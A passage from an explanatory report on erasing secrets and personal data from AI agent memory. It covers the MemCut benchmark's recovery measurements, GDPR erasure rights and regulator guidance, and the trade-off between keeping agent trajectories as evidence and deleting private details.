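| 4 | Board vote on the Project Birch merger, 12 June | Birch and a merger |

None of the four records reveals the secret alone, but these pairs do: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4.

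Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, define forgetting in a way that covers such cases. (They are a different group from the earlier Zhangs.) Let $D$ be the set of records that state the secret, $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of smallest sets of other records that together imply it, and $X$ the set of records the program deletes. The deletion succeeds if

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

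The program has to delete every statement of the secret and at least one record from every set that implies it. In the Harlow example, it can delete the statement along with records 1 and 2, because nothing then connects Harlow to Project Birch. Deleting the statement along with records 1 and 3 would remove just as many records, but records 2 and 4 would still reveal the merger.

### What MemCut measured

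Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, MemCut, with 456 secrets in 15 invented conversations. Each conversation has about 2,900 messages covering work, family and social life over one to three months. On average, eight messages support each secret without stating it, and they form about 16 sets that each imply the secret. Deleting an average of three well-chosen messages leaves none of those sets complete, and no secret needs more than five deletions.

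The tests covered five memory designs and four models. Two of the designs store the conversation word for word, and the other three also write summaries or other text from it. After each deletion, the team asked the model a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets the model got right when the memory system searched its store as usual and gave it the results. Residual recovery is the share it got right when the team skipped the search and gave it every surviving item that came from a statement of the secret or from its supporting messages.

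These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a store that retrieves individual messages:

| What the program deleted | Native recovery (%) | Residual recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| The statement of the secret | 59.9 | 98.2 |
| The statement and the top ten search results for the request | 22.6 | 60.1 |
| The statement and ten messages the model chose from the top twenty | 10.3 | 44.3 |

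The gap between the two measures shows how much the ordinary search misses. Zhang and colleagues express this as the hidden-risk share, which for the last row is

$$\frac{\text{Res} - \text{Nat}}{\text{Res}} = \frac{44.3 - 10.3}{44.3} \approx 76.7\%$$

More than three quarters of the secrets that the model could still work out from the surviving evidence never came up when the assistant searched its own memory. So a user who tested the deletion by asking the assistant would usually conclude that it had worked.

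Across all the designs and models, residual recovery was 85–99% after the program deleted the statement and anything derived from it, and 39–76% after it deleted ten more messages chosen by the model.

Ten extra deletions would have been enough for every secret, so the problem was finding the right messages. The program searched for messages that resembled the deletion request, but its twenty candidates included only about half the supporting evidence. The next table shows how changing the search affected DeepSeek's results on 144 of the secrets.

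| Candidates found | Messages deleted | Unrelated messages among them | Residual recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 50.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 39.6 |

Deleting all twenty candidates barely helped and removed ten more unrelated messages. Searching more widely and still deleting only ten worked much better.

The hardest secrets to delete involved a chain of people or companies. In one example, the user's company had hired a firm owned by the wife of its finance chief. The supporting messages named the people and companies but otherwise used different words from the request. With twenty candidates, the program deleted one message about each of two links in the chain. Each link still had another message supporting it, so the secret remained, just as in the Harlow example when the program deletes records 1 and 3. With fifty candidates, it deleted both messages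 about the marriage, which broke the chain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the program could have found all the supporting messages by following the names in the request from one message to the next, but they didn't test this.

The team designed every secret to have a trail of supporting messages, so the high residual figures don't show how many real secrets have one. To measure residual recovery, the team also gave the model exactly the right evidence, which a real snoop would have to find among thousands of messages. The measure is therefore closer to what a determined attacker could learn than to what a curious colleague would. Native recovery can understate what someone could learn, because it reflects only one question and one search.

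MemCut also doesn't measure how much useful information the deletions remove. The office may need its parking record and its lawyers' invoice, and a user who asks the assistant to forget the merger probably doesn't expect to lose either.

### What European law requires

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must make the correction.

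Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lets people have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. *Right of deletion*, a page from the Spanish tax agency, reproduces the article and its list of grounds. These include when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.

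These rights belong to the person the data is about, who may not be the agent's user. Dana may never have used the office assistant, in which case she can't use its memory settings and has to ask her employer. A summary that mentions her illness is her personal data, just like the original note. The rights don't cover the merger, because the GDPR protects personal data and not company secrets.

The right to erasure has exceptions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists several in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, including for data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. A trajectory that records a disputed payment might qualify, but one that records an ordinary lunch order probably wouldn't.

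Ameur and colleagues argue that destroying keys would help an organisation comply with Article 17, because it could show that no key to the data still exists, even for copies in its backups. This is the engineers' reading of the law, not a regulator's.

Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a law firm's overview, lists documents on AI agents that four authorities published between November 2025 and March 2026. One is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish regulator, AEPD. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, another law firm's summary, the guidance treats persistent memory as a significant compliance risk. It calls for organisations to keep memory separate between users and between purposes, set strict limits on how long they keep it, and design it so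 that people can see, correct and erase their data.

Organisations already struggle with erasure in simpler systems. In 2025, thirty-two European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure requests. They found problems with internal procedures and inadequate methods of anonymising data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026), a brief news summary, also mentions difficulties with backups.

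### Keeping evidence and erasing it

Methods such as WikiTrace depend on keeping trajectories. But someone may later ask for details in a trajectory to be erased, and erasing them can leave a lesson with no evidence to support it.

The conflict is mainly about what the trajectories contain, because deletion itself depends on the links between items. A program can't find the summaries and lessons written from Dana's note unless it recorded which items the model had in its input. DeLLM records these links only as message numbers, so a program can keep the links without the text. The links can still reveal a little. In LinEra, for example, an attacker can see that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it.

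Storing a trajectory in pieces can save some of the evidence. In the caterer example, the request named Dana and her illness, while the caterer replied only that gluten-free meals need 48 hours' notice. If the program stored the whole trajectory as one item, deleting it at Dana's request would erase the reply too, and nobody could check the lesson against it. If it stored the pieces separately, LinEra would treat the reply as an original source because it came from outside the agent. It would erase the message that named Dana, and also the lesson, because the model had read that message when writing it. The reply would survive, and a model could write a new lesson from that alone, without mentioning Dana. Redacting the trajectory before storing it would also leave fewer details to erase. With either method, the remaining pieces, taken together, might still identify her.

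If the program can't separate the evidence from the private details, the office can test the lesson again and record the result as new evidence. A call to the caterer would confirm the 48-hour rule without involving Dana. If a test would be too expensive, the office must either retire a lesson that may be useful or keep one that nobody can trace. If it keeps the lesson, it should at least note in the source record that someone erased the evidence, so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake the lesson for an established fact.

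Time limits on storage lead to a similar choice. The office took eleven weeks to notice the bakery mistake, so if it had deleted trajectories after 30 days, the Good Friday run would have been gone. But the office could still have kept the short source record, including the date that led the office manager to call the bakery, because that record contains no private details.
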